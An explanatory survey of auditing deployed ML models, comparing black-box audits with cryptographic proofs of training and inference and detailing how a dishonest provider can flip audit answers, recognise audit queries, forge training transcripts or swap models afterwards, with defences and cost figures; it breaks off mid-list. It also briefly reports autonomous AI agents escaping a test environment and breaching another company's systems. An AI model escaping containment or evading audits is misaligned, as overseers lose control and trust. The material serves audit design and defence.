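# Black-box audits and proof of training: what each can miss in a manipulated model

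## The two kinds of audit and what each one checks

In an audit of a machine-learning model, an outside party examines the model and decides whether it passes or fails. Insurers, lenders and employers use such models to make decisions about people, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites recent laws in New York City, California and the European Union as signs that audits are becoming a legal duty. Audits take two broad forms. In a *black-box audit*, the auditor chooses inputs for the model and judges it only by its outputs. A *proof of training* is evidence that the model was produced by running a declared training procedure on a particular dataset. The two methods check different things, and a dishonest company can exploit whatever its auditor does not check.

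*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance company whose model approves or denies claims. Every denied claim saves the company money. The company may deploy the model only if an auditor finds that it decides at least 95% of claims correctly. The company is the *provider*, which trains the model, runs it and sends out the answers, and may be dishonest. The *auditor* is the outside party that decides whether the model passes. Luck and colleagues assume that the auditor follows the rules but would read any secret left in view, so the provider also has secrets to protect.

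### What a black-box audit measures

The auditor needs an *audit set*, a collection of inputs with correct answers where the test calls for them. For the insurer these are past or invented claims, each with the decision it should have received. Write h for the model and S for an audit set of n claims. The quantity to measure is the error rate:

error(h, S) = (number of claims in S that h decides wrongly) / n

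Accuracy is one minus the error rate. The model passes if error(h, S) ≤ t, where t is a threshold announced in advance, here 0.05.

A fairness audit has the same form with a different measurement. The *demographic parity gap* is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

gap(h, S) = | share of group 1 approved − share of group 2 approved |

The model passes if the gap is at most some tolerance ε. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, state this test for an auditor who has no access to the model itself, its training data, code or documentation. The test needs only the model's decisions and each person's group, not the correct answers.

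Twelve claims, six from each of two groups, are enough to show how the two measures behave. Four of the six claims in each group are valid. Model A approves all four valid claims from group 1 but only two of the four from group 2. Model B makes the same decisions, except that it approves one invalid claim from group 1 and denies one more valid claim from group 2. A third model denies every claim.

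| Model | Approved, group 1 | Approved, group 2 | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 10/12 (83%) | 1/3 |
| B | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 8/12 (67%) | 2/3 |
| Denies all | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4/12 (33%) | 0 |

The model that pays nobody has a perfect parity score, so an auditor who cares about both properties has to test both. The approval counts for A and B come from *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026), which uses them to make a different point. If the audit set leaves out the two claims on which A and B disagree, the auditor receives identical answers from both models and can't tell them apart from the audit record, even though one has twice the gap of the other.

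### What a proof of training establishes

Here the claim concerns the model's origin:

h = Train(D, r)

D is the training dataset, r is the set of random choices made during training (such as the starting weights and the order of the examples), and Train is a procedure that both sides know. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) lists what can go wrong when nobody checks the training: a provider could ship a model built by hand, mix in data it had no right to use, or skip parts of the training. The insurer, for example, could write a rule into the model that denies every claim above a certain sum and present it as something the model had learned.

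Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) gave an earlier definition in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. It requires the verifier to accept a truthful account of the training with high probability. The verifier must also reject, with high probability, any account that names a different dataset and that an adversary could feasibly compute. They were partly motivated by dissatisfaction with black-box audits. A model can hide its capabilities, and an auditor who knows the training data has a better idea of where to look.

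Choi and colleagues give two reasons why checking the claim by repeating the training and comparing the results fails in practice. Hardware noise means that two runs never end in exactly the same weights, and a government that repeated every run would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. A later section covers methods that need less computing power.

Even a perfect proof of this kind takes the dataset D as given. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) explicitly assumes that the dataset is authentic and excludes from its threat model a provider who can freely choose or forge it. It describes this as consistent with the existing literature on proofs of training. This is a large assumption for an auditor, because the insurer assembles the data.

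### Three things an auditor may want to know

It helps to distinguish the model's behaviour on the audit set, its behaviour on the population the auditor drew that set from, and how the provider made the model.

A black-box audit directly measures the first of these, the model's performance on the audit sample. Policyholders care about the second, which for accuracy is the probability that the model errs on a claim picked at random from the whole population. Inferring the second from the first is sound when the auditor has drawn a large enough random sample and the provider has not fitted the model to it. If the provider has fitted the model to the sample, the two error rates can differ widely. Luck and colleagues express the difference with two predicates, one that holds if the model passes on this particular audit set and another that holds if it would pass, with a probability above a set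 level, on a new set from the same population. Most of the schemes they examined certify only the first predicate.

Suppose that 60 of every 100 claims are valid and the insurer wants to deny 90. A model that does this approves at most 10 valid claims and wrongly denies at least 50, so its accuracy on the population cannot exceed 50%. It would fail an audit that measured population accuracy against a 95% bar. It can pass only if it treats the audit set differently from all other claims. Luck and colleagues produced models of that type through honest training on forged data.

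The third matter, how the provider made the model, can be important in its own right. Policharla (2024), in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, gives the example of American health insurance, where the law allows premiums to depend only on location, age, tobacco use, plan category and whether the plan covers dependents. Deleting race and gender from the data is not enough, because household income, number of dependents, age and location together are often good proxies for both. Policharla concludes that the audit has to cover the entire training process.

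A model's score does not show how it was trained, and honest training does not guarantee a good score. An auditor can require both that error(h, S) ≤ t and that h = Train(D, r). This combined test still covers only the audit set and the training procedure. Inferring the model's behaviour on the population requires the same condition as before.

### Why providers keep weights and data secret

The simplest arrangement would be to give the auditor full access to the weights and training data. Providers resist this because both are trade secrets and the data often contain personal information. They also worry about much weaker access. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders have used ordinary queries to infer characteristics of a model, extract training data and distil a model, which means training a copy on its answers. Policharla gives the public a reason to be wary of full access too, which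 is that auditors have typically been for-profit firms paid by the companies they examine. In practice, access can be narrow. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

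### Commit, prove, deploy

Cryptography offers a way to check a secret model without seeing it. Three tools do most of the work.

A *commitment* is a short value that fixes a model or dataset without revealing it. The provider feeds the model and a random string into a public function, such as a cryptographic hash, and publishes the result. The commitment has to be *hiding*, meaning nobody can learn anything about the model from it, and *binding*, meaning the provider cannot later find a second model that produces the same value.

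A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For the insurer, the statement might be that the model inside this commitment errs on at most 5% of these claims. The claims and the commitment are public, while the model stays private. An honest provider with a good enough model can always complete the proof, and a cheating one has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. According to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), this second property prevents a language model's trainer from substituting other weights, changing the declared architecture, or claiming a score that the committed weights do not attain on the given test data. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used such proofs to certify accuracy and fairness scores of secret models on public inputs. Such a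 certificate is still a black-box audit in substance, because the result depends only on the model's outputs. But it removes one weakness of an ordinary black-box audit, which is that the auditor has to trust that the outputs came from the model under audit.

A prover can prove the statement "h = Train(D, r)" in the same manner, with commitments to both the model h and the data D. Melissaris and colleagues define their proof of training this way, and their verifier sees neither the model nor the data.

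Then there is the *proof of inference*, which establishes that the committed model computed a given answer. As Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe it, the provider first publishes a commitment to the weights and afterwards proves, for any answer, that the computation used those weights. The tools fit together in three steps:

1. **Commit.** The insurer publishes a commitment to its model and, for a proof of training, another to its data.
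2. **Prove.** It proves to the auditor that the committed model meets the accuracy threshold, or came from the declared training, or both. If the proof holds, the auditor approves the commitment and may sign it.
3. **Deploy.** With each decision on a customer's claim, the insurer supplies a proof of inference against the approved commitment.

Without the third step, the insurer could pass with one model and then use another, and customers would have little chance of noticing. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists substitutions that a language-model company could make without changing the product name, including a smaller model, a coarser number format, a different hidden prompt and a stored answer to a similar question. At low rates, none of these can be detected from the visible text alone.

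Proofs of inference differ in how thoroughly they check a model's work and how much computation they need. *Sable* (2026) proves a language model's computation exactly. It takes 40 to 64 times less proving time per parameter and token than the older system zkLLM, but part of that gain comes from faster hardware, and *Sable* does not yet hide the weights. Song's system saves work by checking a random sample of the computation, but at its default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the generated tokens in every response and still be accepted. Even an exact proof of inference shows only which model gave the answer, so the proof is still valid if the approved model wrongly denies a claim.

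### When the provider learns the audit data

The three steps leave open when the provider gets to see the audit set, and a good deal depends on it.

The audit set may be public from the start. Luck and colleagues cite proof systems, for decision trees and for image-recognition networks, whose designers suggest testing accuracy on a public dataset. A provider can then study the audit set before training a model.

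In a second arrangement, the auditor picks the audit set but shows it to the provider before the provider has committed to a model. Luck and colleagues' general description of a broad class of existing schemes follows this order, and they report that it is also typical when one company audits another's model. The commitment still prevents the provider from swapping the model later, but the provider has already seen the audit set when it chooses which model to commit to. In one published fairness scheme, the provider even supplies the audit data itself, as synthetic records generated from its own training data.

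In the third case, the provider commits first and the auditor draws the data afterwards, producing a *fresh audit set*. A later section covers protocols that enforce this order, which is less common than one might expect. Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published schemes and found that most either do not specify when the provider sees the audit data or accept the provider's training data or model without verification.

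An audit's protection depends on what the provider knows about the audit data when it fixes the model. The date the audit set was compiled matters only as a clue to that knowledge. In a scheme by Kang and colleagues, one of the nine, the provider commits to its model and the client commits to a test set before the client reveals the set. The provider therefore could not train on the test data, even though the data already existed. A nominally private set gives little protection once part of it has leaked, since the attacks of Luck and colleagues still worked when the provider knew only a small fraction of the audit data.

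An insurer can know what claims usually look like without undermining the audit, because the auditor wants it to train a model that handles those claims well. The problem arises if the insurer knows which particular claims the auditor will use. A secret test set that already exists can leak through a careless employee, a bribe or an earlier audit that used the same questions. Data that the auditor has not yet drawn cannot leak, because neither side knows them.

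## Answers changed during a black-box audit

Meta runs the Ad Library, a public, keyword-searchable database of the ads on Facebook and Instagram. When scam ads flooded both sites in Japan, regulators there searched the library to check how well Meta was dealing with them. A Reuters investigation from the end of 2025, which appears in Malay Mail's *‘Not findable’* (2026), describes Meta's response using internal documents. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find such ads, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. One memo reported that the searches had found fewer than 100 in a week and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the identity checks on advertisers that Meta had feared. Meta added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for use in other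 markets.

Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, denied that this was misleading. The company had removed the scam ads from its platforms as well as from the library, and Stone argued that fewer scam ads in the library mean fewer on the platform. But that follows only if the searches give a fair sample of all ads, and they no longer do when staff clean up the specific searches that regulators run. Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser instead would have cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue.

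Meta had to delete actual ads to improve its results, but a company that serves a model's answers can cheat more easily by recognising the auditor's queries and sending back different answers from the ones its users get. The insurer could leave its claims model unchanged and overrule it whenever a claim comes from the auditor. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that regulators usually have to announce an audit in advance, which often makes the queries easy to recognise. They also mention a study of Facebook's recommendation algorithm that was criticised when discrepancies emerged between the algorithm's behaviour before and during the study. Such a discrepancy can be innocent, and the auditor cannot tell from the answers alone whether it is.

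### How few answers have to change

For a fairness audit, the number can be tiny. Let the audit set contain n₁ people from group 1 and n₂ from group 2, and suppose the model approves group 1 more often. Turning one approval in group 1 into a denial lowers that group's approval rate by 1/n₁. Turning one denial in group 2 into an approval raises that group's rate by 1/n₂. Either change narrows the demographic parity gap, and the bigger step is always the one in the smaller group. A single flipped answer therefore closes at most 1/n_min of the gap, where n_min is the size of the smaller group. The provider has to bring the gap down to the tolerance ε, so the number m of flipped answers must satisfy

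m ≥ (gap − ε) × n_min, rounded up to a whole number.

Godinot and colleagues prove this bound. Suppose the auditor tests 400 people, 200 from each group, with a tolerance of 0.05. The model approves 112 people in group 1 (56%) and 100 in group 2 (50%), so the gap is 0.06 and the provider fails. To pass, the provider needs to hide a disparity of 0.01, which takes 0.01 × 200 = 2 changed answers. If it reports two of the group 1 approvals as denials, that group's rate falls to 55% and the provider passes.

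Cheating is even easier when the groups differ in size. With 360 people in one group and 40 in the other, flipping one answer in the smaller group changes its rate by 0.025, which is more than enough to hide the same disparity.

A very bad model has to change more answers to pass an accuracy audit. The insurer that wants to deny 90 of every 100 claims decides at least half of all claims wrongly, and each changed answer corrects only one error. To reach 95% accuracy, it would have to change at least 180 of 400 answers. It can still do this if it recognises every query and knows the right decisions, so the larger number of changes makes the audit harder to fool only if the auditor has some way of noticing them.

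### Checking against answers known in advance

One such means is to slip in queries whose answers the auditor already has. Suppose that for k of the queries in the audit set, the auditor knows what the provider's system tells ordinary users. If the provider flips any of these, the mismatch gives it away. Let q be the probability that a check query looks like any other query, so that the provider does not know to leave it alone. If the provider flips m of the n answers, each check has a probability of q × m/n of exposing it. All k checks miss with probability (1 − qm/n)^k, which gives

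P(caught) = 1 − (1 − qm/n)^k.

In the example, m = 2 and n = 400. With q = 0.8, the value Godinot and colleagues use in their illustrations, each check has a 0.4% chance of catching the provider. Five checks catch it 2% of the time, and fifty catch it 18% of the time. Even if the provider could never recognise a check, fifty would catch it only 22% of the time. The formula treats the checks as independent draws, which is a good approximation when k is small. An exact count, again assuming the provider never recognises a check, shows that an auditor would need to know 311 of the 400 answers beforehand to have a 95% chance of catching a provider that flipped two. An auditor who knew that many could measure the gap with little help from the provider.

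Godinot and colleagues suggest crowdsourcing the known answers or querying the provider's public interface for them. The public interface shows what the system tells users. If people judge the right answers instead, a mismatch may only mean that an honest model made a mistake. For an insurer with no public interface, the auditor would probably have to collect decisions from customers.

### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

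The provider can get by with two flips because it knows exactly which 400 people count. The remedy that Godinot and colleagues propose takes that knowledge away:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large *candidate set* of inputs.
2. The provider labels every candidate with its model's answer and sends the auditor a short digest, which commits it to those labels.
3. The auditor picks the audit set at random from the candidates and reads only those labels, without the provider learning which ones they are.
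4. The auditor computes the gap from the labels it has read.

The third step uses *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method for fetching a database entry without revealing to the database's owner which entry was fetched. The provider arranges its labels in a table. To read from column 7, the auditor writes a list of zeros with a one in seventh place and encrypts it so that the provider cannot tell the one from the zeros. The provider multiplies its table by the encrypted list, which it can do without decrypting anything, and returns the result. The zeros remove every column except the seventh, and only the auditor can decrypt the result. The auditor can also use the digest to check that the provider did not change the table between queries.

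A retrieval takes only about 0.12 seconds and 855 kibibytes of traffic for a one-gibibyte table, and 3.6 seconds for an eight-gibibyte table. The provider could also hide the queries by running its model directly on encrypted inputs, but a neural network would need a similar multiplication for every layer.

A provider can still flip answers when the audit set is hidden. Suppose the same model is audited with a balanced candidate set of 2,000 people, from which the auditor reads 400. Reducing the gap among the candidates from 0.06 to 0.05 takes 10 flips. That is 0.5% of the answers, the same share as before, so each check query is no more likely to hit a flipped answer. But the gap in a random sample varies, so a provider exactly at the tolerance would pass only about half the time. To improve its odds, it must push the gap well below the tolerance. Removing the gap altogether takes 60 flips,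 or 3% of the answers, and fifty check queries would then catch the provider 70% of the time instead of 18%.

Godinot and colleagues give a general formula. To pass with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough for the provider to flip

m = (gap − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min

answers, rounded up, where the gap is now the one among the candidates and N_min is the size of the smaller group there. The square root is a safety margin against an unlucky sample. The formula gives a sufficient number of flips, and a provider may manage with fewer. For small audit sets it is very cautious. With 200 people in the smaller group and a 95% chance of passing, the margin is 0.21, which exceeds any tolerance a regulator is likely to set. The provider then cannot satisfy the formula even by removing the gap completely.

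### Results on credit, criminal justice and hate speech data

Godinot and colleagues applied these formulas to tree-based models trained on three datasets: credit card defaults, COMPAS (records used to predict whether defendants will reoffend) and HateDay (Twitter posts labelled for hate speech). In each case, the provider tries to hide half of its gap, the auditor reads half of the candidate set, and the provider wants an 80% chance of passing the hidden audit. The last two columns give the probability of catching the provider with 50 check queries.

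| Data and grouping | Gap | Smaller group's share | Flips, ordinary audit | Flips, hidden audit | Caught, ordinary | Caught, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, gender | 0.028 | 40% | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit, education | 0.044 | 18% | 27 | 107 | 15% | 27% |
| Credit, marriage | 0.009 | 46% | 14 | 56 | 8% | 15% |
| Credit, age | 0.027 | 37% | 34 | 134 | 18% | 33% |
| COMPAS, gender | 0.148 | 19% | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
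| COMPAS, race | 0.164 | 34% | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| HateDay, language | 0.008 | 8% | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The hidden audit makes detection up to twice as likely, but much of that increase comes from how the calculation is set up. In all seven rows, the safety margin is larger than the tolerance, so the calculation defaults to a provider that removes its whole gap. In the ordinary audit, the same provider removes only half its gap, so the share of flipped answers doubles in the hidden audit. A provider willing to accept a lower chance of passing would flip fewer answers and be less likely to be detected.

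The hidden audit works poorly on HateDay, where it catches the provider only 2.8% of the time. It catches the provider 15% of the time for marriage in the credit data, where the gap is about as small. The main difference is that the smaller group makes up 8% of the candidates in HateDay and 46% in the credit data. On HateDay, the provider needs to flip only 26 of 36,450 answers, and by the detection formula the auditor would need about 1,200 check queries for an even chance of finding a flipped answer. Godinot and colleagues recommend large candidate sets with a substantial number of people from each group, and sampling that keeps the groups balanced. Both measures help only if the auditor can find enough people from the smaller group.

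The candidate set also has to be representative. The auditor and the provider both know who is in it, so the provider can treat those people fairly without changing how it treats anyone else.

### Changing the model after the audit

A provider can also answer every query truthfully and misbehave later. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, studied a company that replaces its model once the audit is over. They assume that the new model must repeat the old answers on the audit set S, because the auditor could ask those questions again. They also assume that the auditor knows the family H of models the company uses, such as linear classifiers. After the audit, the company can switch to any model in

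V = { h′ in H : h′(x) = h(x) for every x in S }.

An estimate of the gap is *manipulation-proof* to within α if it is off by at most α no matter which model in V the company adopts.

A random sample can give an accurate estimate for the original model and still fail this test. Suppose group 1 has 200 people, the family H contains a model for every possible pattern of decisions about them, and all the models deny everyone in group 2. The auditor samples 100 people from group 1 and finds 50 approvals, which matches the true rate of 50%. The company can then switch to a model that keeps those answers but approves any number of the other 100 people, from none to all, so the gap can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75.

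When the family is more restricted, each answer rules out many models, and an auditor can choose queries to rule out as many as possible. Yan and Zhang describe the best deterministic strategy as a game against an adversary who always gives the least helpful answer. The auditor picks each query to leave the fewest further queries against that adversary, and stops once the gaps of all the remaining models lie within 2α of each other. No deterministic strategy needs fewer queries in the worst case, but finding the best query is computationally intractable. Their practical alternative uses randomness and needs only slightly more queries, though the auditor has to train many models of the company's type.

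Large modern models take away most of this advantage. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that if the model family can fit any set of answers, no way of choosing queries beats random sampling. If the audit covers a share s₁ of everyone in group 1 and s₂ of everyone in group 2, the possible values of the gap after the audit, counting its direction, span a range of

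2 − (s₁ + s₂).

This expression depends on neither the answers nor the method of choosing the queries. Before any audit the range is 2, from −1 (only group 2 gets approvals) to +1 (only group 1 does). Auditing 10% of each group narrows it to 1.8, and auditing 95% narrows it to 0.1. The range narrows this slowly because, when every pattern of answers is possible, the answer about one person gives no information about anyone else. An auditor who does not know the model family is in the same position, because they cannot rule out any pattern. This result applies to a model that can change after the audit. Random sampling does as badly as every other method in that case, but it works much better when the model is fixed.

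Real models do not fit every pattern, so the same paper tests 500 configurations of linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and boosted trees to measure how much freedom each leaves a company after a random audit of 10% of the data. On two of three datasets, the most flexible configurations came close to the maximum range of 2. On the two larger datasets, the configurations an honest company would choose for their accuracy left it very little freedom. But a company that wants to evade audits can pick a more flexible configuration, which in most cases reduced accuracy by less than 1%. The paper concludes that regulators should have more than black-box access or should demand certificates.

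Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, let the company watch the auditor's running estimate and corrupt its answers in response. Their auditor replaces each question with many similar ones and takes the most common answer. The number of similar questions grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2β)², where β combines the chance that the company corrupts an answer with the chance that a similar question has a different true answer. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.4 multiplies that number by 16. The method requires that the company corrupt any given answer with a probability below one half, whatever has happened so far. This is a generous assumption, because a dishonest company could always lie about a certain kind of claim, and asking about similar claims would then produce the same lie.

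### What the auditor knows and the provider does not

An auditor can also check the provider's answers against its own knowledge of the task. With a reference dataset of correct labels, it could require the answers to show parity between the groups and to disagree with the labels no more often than a good model's would. An insurer that approved bad claims from one group to close the gap in approval rates would then look suspiciously inaccurate.

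Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that this fails if the reference dataset is public, as a published benchmark is. A dishonest provider can then run both tests itself and search for answers that pass them. At least one such set of answers must exist, since otherwise the auditor could have called the provider unfair without an audit.

A private dataset can help the auditor. The provider no longer knows where the limit on disagreement lies, so its best plan is to change as few of its model's answers as possible to close the gap between groups. Whether the auditor notices depends on δ (unrelated to the passing probability above), the distance between the auditor's labels and the nearest set of answers with no gap, and τ, the amount of disagreement with the labels that the auditor tolerates. If the auditor treats all models within its tolerance as equally likely, the probability of detection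 depends on the ratio δ/τ and the size of the audit set, rising from zero when δ = 0 to 100% when δ = τ.

Detection therefore fails when the true labels are perfectly fair. Equalizing the answers across groups then doesn't move them away from the labels, so the manipulation doesn't lower the provider's apparent accuracy. The auditor does best on a task where the correct answers differ between groups and good models rarely err, because there a provider has to visibly lower its accuracy to fake parity.

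To measure how much a provider could hide in practice, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues trained models to predict employment from US census data for Minnesota and to recognise attributes such as smiling in photographs of celebrities. They manipulated the audit answers with four standard techniques for making models fairer. A dishonest provider applies such a technique only to the answers it gives the auditor, not to those it gives users. Providers could conceal fairness gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. Honest models already disagreed with the labels on roughly 10% to 20% of the queries, so a dishonest provider can hide its changes among ordinary errors.

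They then set the tolerance at the error rate of the best model they could train and raised the number of queries from 100 to 5,000. In one of four settings, recognising smiles, the gap that a provider could hide shrank to zero. Smiles are easy to recognise, so good models make few errors and the auditor can set a strict tolerance. In the other three, some of the gap stayed hidden however many queries the auditor used. Deciding insurance claims is probably more like predicting employment, one of those three, than recognising smiles.

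### What a proof of training adds

A proof of training does not, on its own, protect against flipped answers. The insurer can train its model exactly as declared, prove that it did so, run the model on the auditor's 400 claims, and alter two of the results before sending them. The proof is still valid because it covers only how the weights were produced.

With proofs of inference, the two altered results would fail the check. If the auditor and the customers both receive such proofs against the same commitment, flipping is no longer possible, even if no one has proved the training.

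The provider could then build the deception into the model, for example with a rule that approves any claim resembling the auditor's. Its answers would still pass proofs of inference. A proof of training rules out hand-written rules, but not rules that the model learned from its training data.

Proving every answer to every customer takes a lot of computation. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) describes OATH, a system that needs less because the provider does not have to prove each answer. For each query, the provider runs its model as usual, and the provider and customer add a pair of digital signatures, a hash commitment and one extra round of communication to flip a fair coin. The customer can post the commitment to a web server for the auditor to collect later. The auditor then uses probabilistic checks to test whether the answers were correct and came from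 the certified model.

OATH can also measure fairness on customers' own queries. Luck and colleagues point out that a provider who chooses the dataset behind OATH's initial certificate could forge the data, but that the auditor can use the results for real customers instead. The provider then has no separate audit queries to recognise, and to make its answers look fair, it has to treat the customers who receive them fairly.

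## How training is proved, and at what cost

Training repeats one small calculation many times, so most proofs of training check that calculation and then check that each repetition starts where the last one ended. Suppose the insurer's model has a single weight, w. It scores a claim by multiplying w by a feature x of the claim, and the correct score is y. One step of *gradient descent*, the standard training method, then goes like this:

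1. The provider takes the next batch from the committed data. Here the batch is one claim, with x = 2 and y = 1.6.
2. It computes the *gradient*, the rate at which the error measure ½(wx − y)² changes with w. This equals (wx − y)x. If w = 0.5, the gradient is (1 − 1.6) × 2 = −1.2.
3. It moves the weight against the gradient, scaled by a *learning rate*. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.62.
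4. It saves 0.62, or commits to it, and the next step starts from there. A saved copy of the weights is a *checkpoint*.

Real batches contain many examples and real models have up to hundreds of billions of weights, but the auditor still has to check whether the declared batch and rule turn the old weights into the new ones, such as 0.5 into 0.62. The auditor can redo the calculation, verify a cryptographic proof of it, or rely on a signature from a trusted chip.

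### Re-running parts of a transcript

Jia and colleagues introduced partial re-running in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). They wanted a developer to be able to show that it had done the work of training a model and had not stolen it. The developer keeps a *transcript* of the run. According to Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, this contains the weights at every k-th step, the examples that the developer used in between, cryptographic signatures of those examples, and the settings of the training program. The auditor loads one checkpoint, trains for k steps on the listed examples, and compares the result W′ with the developer's next checkpoint W. The segment passes if

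distance(W′, W) < δ,

where δ is a tolerance that the auditor sets in advance. To save computing power, the auditor checks only the few largest changes in each pass through the data. Jia and colleagues expected false transcripts to contain unusually large jumps.

Choi and colleagues designed *proof-of-training-data* with a more determined opponent in mind. Proof-of-learning only has to stop false transcripts that take less compute than honest training, because a thief gains nothing from one that takes more. An insurer that wants to hide what it trained on may be willing to use more compute. In proof-of-training-data, the auditor again receives the data, the code and the checkpoints, and the provider has to trust the auditor to keep them secret.

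Most of their new tests avoid retraining. They found that a language model temporarily overfits to whatever it has just read, and they measure this with

memorisation(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on example d,

where a lower loss means a better prediction. The score for an example usually peaks at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on it and then declines. Invented checkpoints lack this peak. If the provider skipped part of a declared batch, the skipped examples score like held-out text. When the auditor scores 1% of the data, these tests cost about 1.3% as much computation as the training run.

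Undeclared data are harder to catch, because the auditor cannot score examples it does not know about. Re-running the segment where the data were used exposes them, because the weights come out different. In the main experiment, a GPT-2 language model with 124 million parameters trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000, so the auditor must repeat 5.6% of the training for each segment it checks. A large addition to one segment makes the weights move noticeably further, so the auditor can tell which segment to re-run. A modest addition to a few segments does not produce this noticeable change, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect backdoors trained this way.

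### How false transcripts passed

A *false training transcript* describes a training run that did not happen that way. Some authors call producing one "data forging", because the provider makes it look as if a different dataset had led to the same weights. Forged training data are different, because the provider does train on them and its transcript is true.

The simplest false transcript lists the finished weights as the starting point of training. A subtler one starts from weights that look random but are close to the finished ones. Jia and colleagues had argued from experiments that faking a transcript would take at least as much work as training, but later attacks proved them wrong, in large part because of the tolerance δ.

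Auditors need a tolerance because computers store most numbers in *floating-point* format, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round after every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. With four significant digits, (1,000 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 1,000, while 1,000 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 1,001. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many threads, and the order in which it combines the parts can vary from run to run, so an auditor who required identical weights would fail honest providers.

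A cheat can exploit that margin by inventing a series of checkpoints that leads from a plausible start to the finished model, each a tiny distance from the last. If training on the listed examples would also barely move the weights, the auditor's re-run of a segment and the next invented checkpoint both end up close to the segment's start. The two therefore agree to within δ, even though no training produced the invented checkpoint. With δ = 0.02, 51 such segments cover a distance of 1.

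Fang and colleagues found that an earlier attack of this kind worked only because its designers had assumed very lax settings, under which a model could be 10% off after 100 steps. Shorter segments and a smaller tolerance stopped it. But they then built attacks that worked across different settings and needed a fraction of the computation. They also exploited the rule for choosing segments. A provider who knows that the auditor re-runs the segments with the largest changes can make sure those segments are genuine. They concluded that nobody can design a provably robust version of proof-of-learning without a better theory of how training behaves.

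### How later systems responded

One response is to measure the error relative to how far the weights moved. Choi and colleagues adopt such a test from Fang and colleagues. If the segment starts at W₀, the relative error is

distance(W′, W) / ½[distance(W′, W₀) + distance(W, W₀)].

Taking tiny steps no longer helps a trainer who cheats. Suppose the re-run moves the weights by 0.001, and the invented checkpoint lies 0.001 from the same starting point, at a right angle to that move. The two endpoints are only 0.0014 apart, but the relative error, which divides that distance by the step length, is 1.41. It would be the same if both steps were a thousand times longer.

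Choi and colleagues also take the starting weights and the order of the examples out of the provider's hands. Both follow from a seed that the provider computes by hashing every training example:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r).

Here H is a public hash function and r is a 32-bit number. Changing one bit of one example changes the whole training order and the starting weights. The provider therefore can't pick convenient starting weights. It also can't design an example to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it doesn't know what the weights will be when that example comes up. The provider does choose r, so that it can run several experiments on the same data, and this gives it about 4.3 billion seeds to pick from. Choi and colleagues present this as a set of heuristics and do not claim a security proof.

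A more thorough response is to remove the noise so that the auditor can demand an exact match. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that fixing the order of operations makes the training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight Nvidia H100 chips exactly repeatable, with an overhead of 1.6% to 8.2%. Exact repeatability is harder to achieve when developers split individual layers across several chips, as they do with large models. The existing repeatable settings for that case reduce communication bandwidth between chips by 64% to 89%.

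*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes the most recent of these transcript systems, which uses exact replay and does the re-running on the provider's own machine. After every training step, a program adds a signed record to a chain. The record contains a hash of the batch and compact fingerprints of the weights and of the optimizer's state (the running averages that many training methods keep) before and after the step. The program immediately replays about 1% of the steps and checks that they match. The auditor later works through the chain, which takes little memory. Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, the system made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory.

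The auditor now has to trust a program that runs on a computer the provider controls. Liu and Sharma obfuscate its code and assume that the provider cannot alter, extract or imitate it. They call this an engineering assumption, and it is a much weaker basis for trust than the mathematics behind a cryptographic proof. They also describe a version that uses cryptographic proofs instead of obfuscation, but the speeds above are for the obfuscated program.

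The other limit is that the verifier replays only a sample of the training steps. At a 1% sampling rate, a provider that falsifies one step escapes replay 99% of the time, and it would have to falsify 299 steps before the chance of detection reached 95%. Liu and Sharma caught nearly every attack large enough to poison a model in their tests, but they had spread the undeclared data evenly over the run. A provider that confined the data to a few steps would be much more likely to escape detection.

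### Zero-knowledge proofs of a training step

Re-running a step requires somebody to see the weights and the data. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. In the one-weight example, the provider commits to w, x, y and the new weight w′, and proves that the hidden numbers satisfy three equations:

- p = wx
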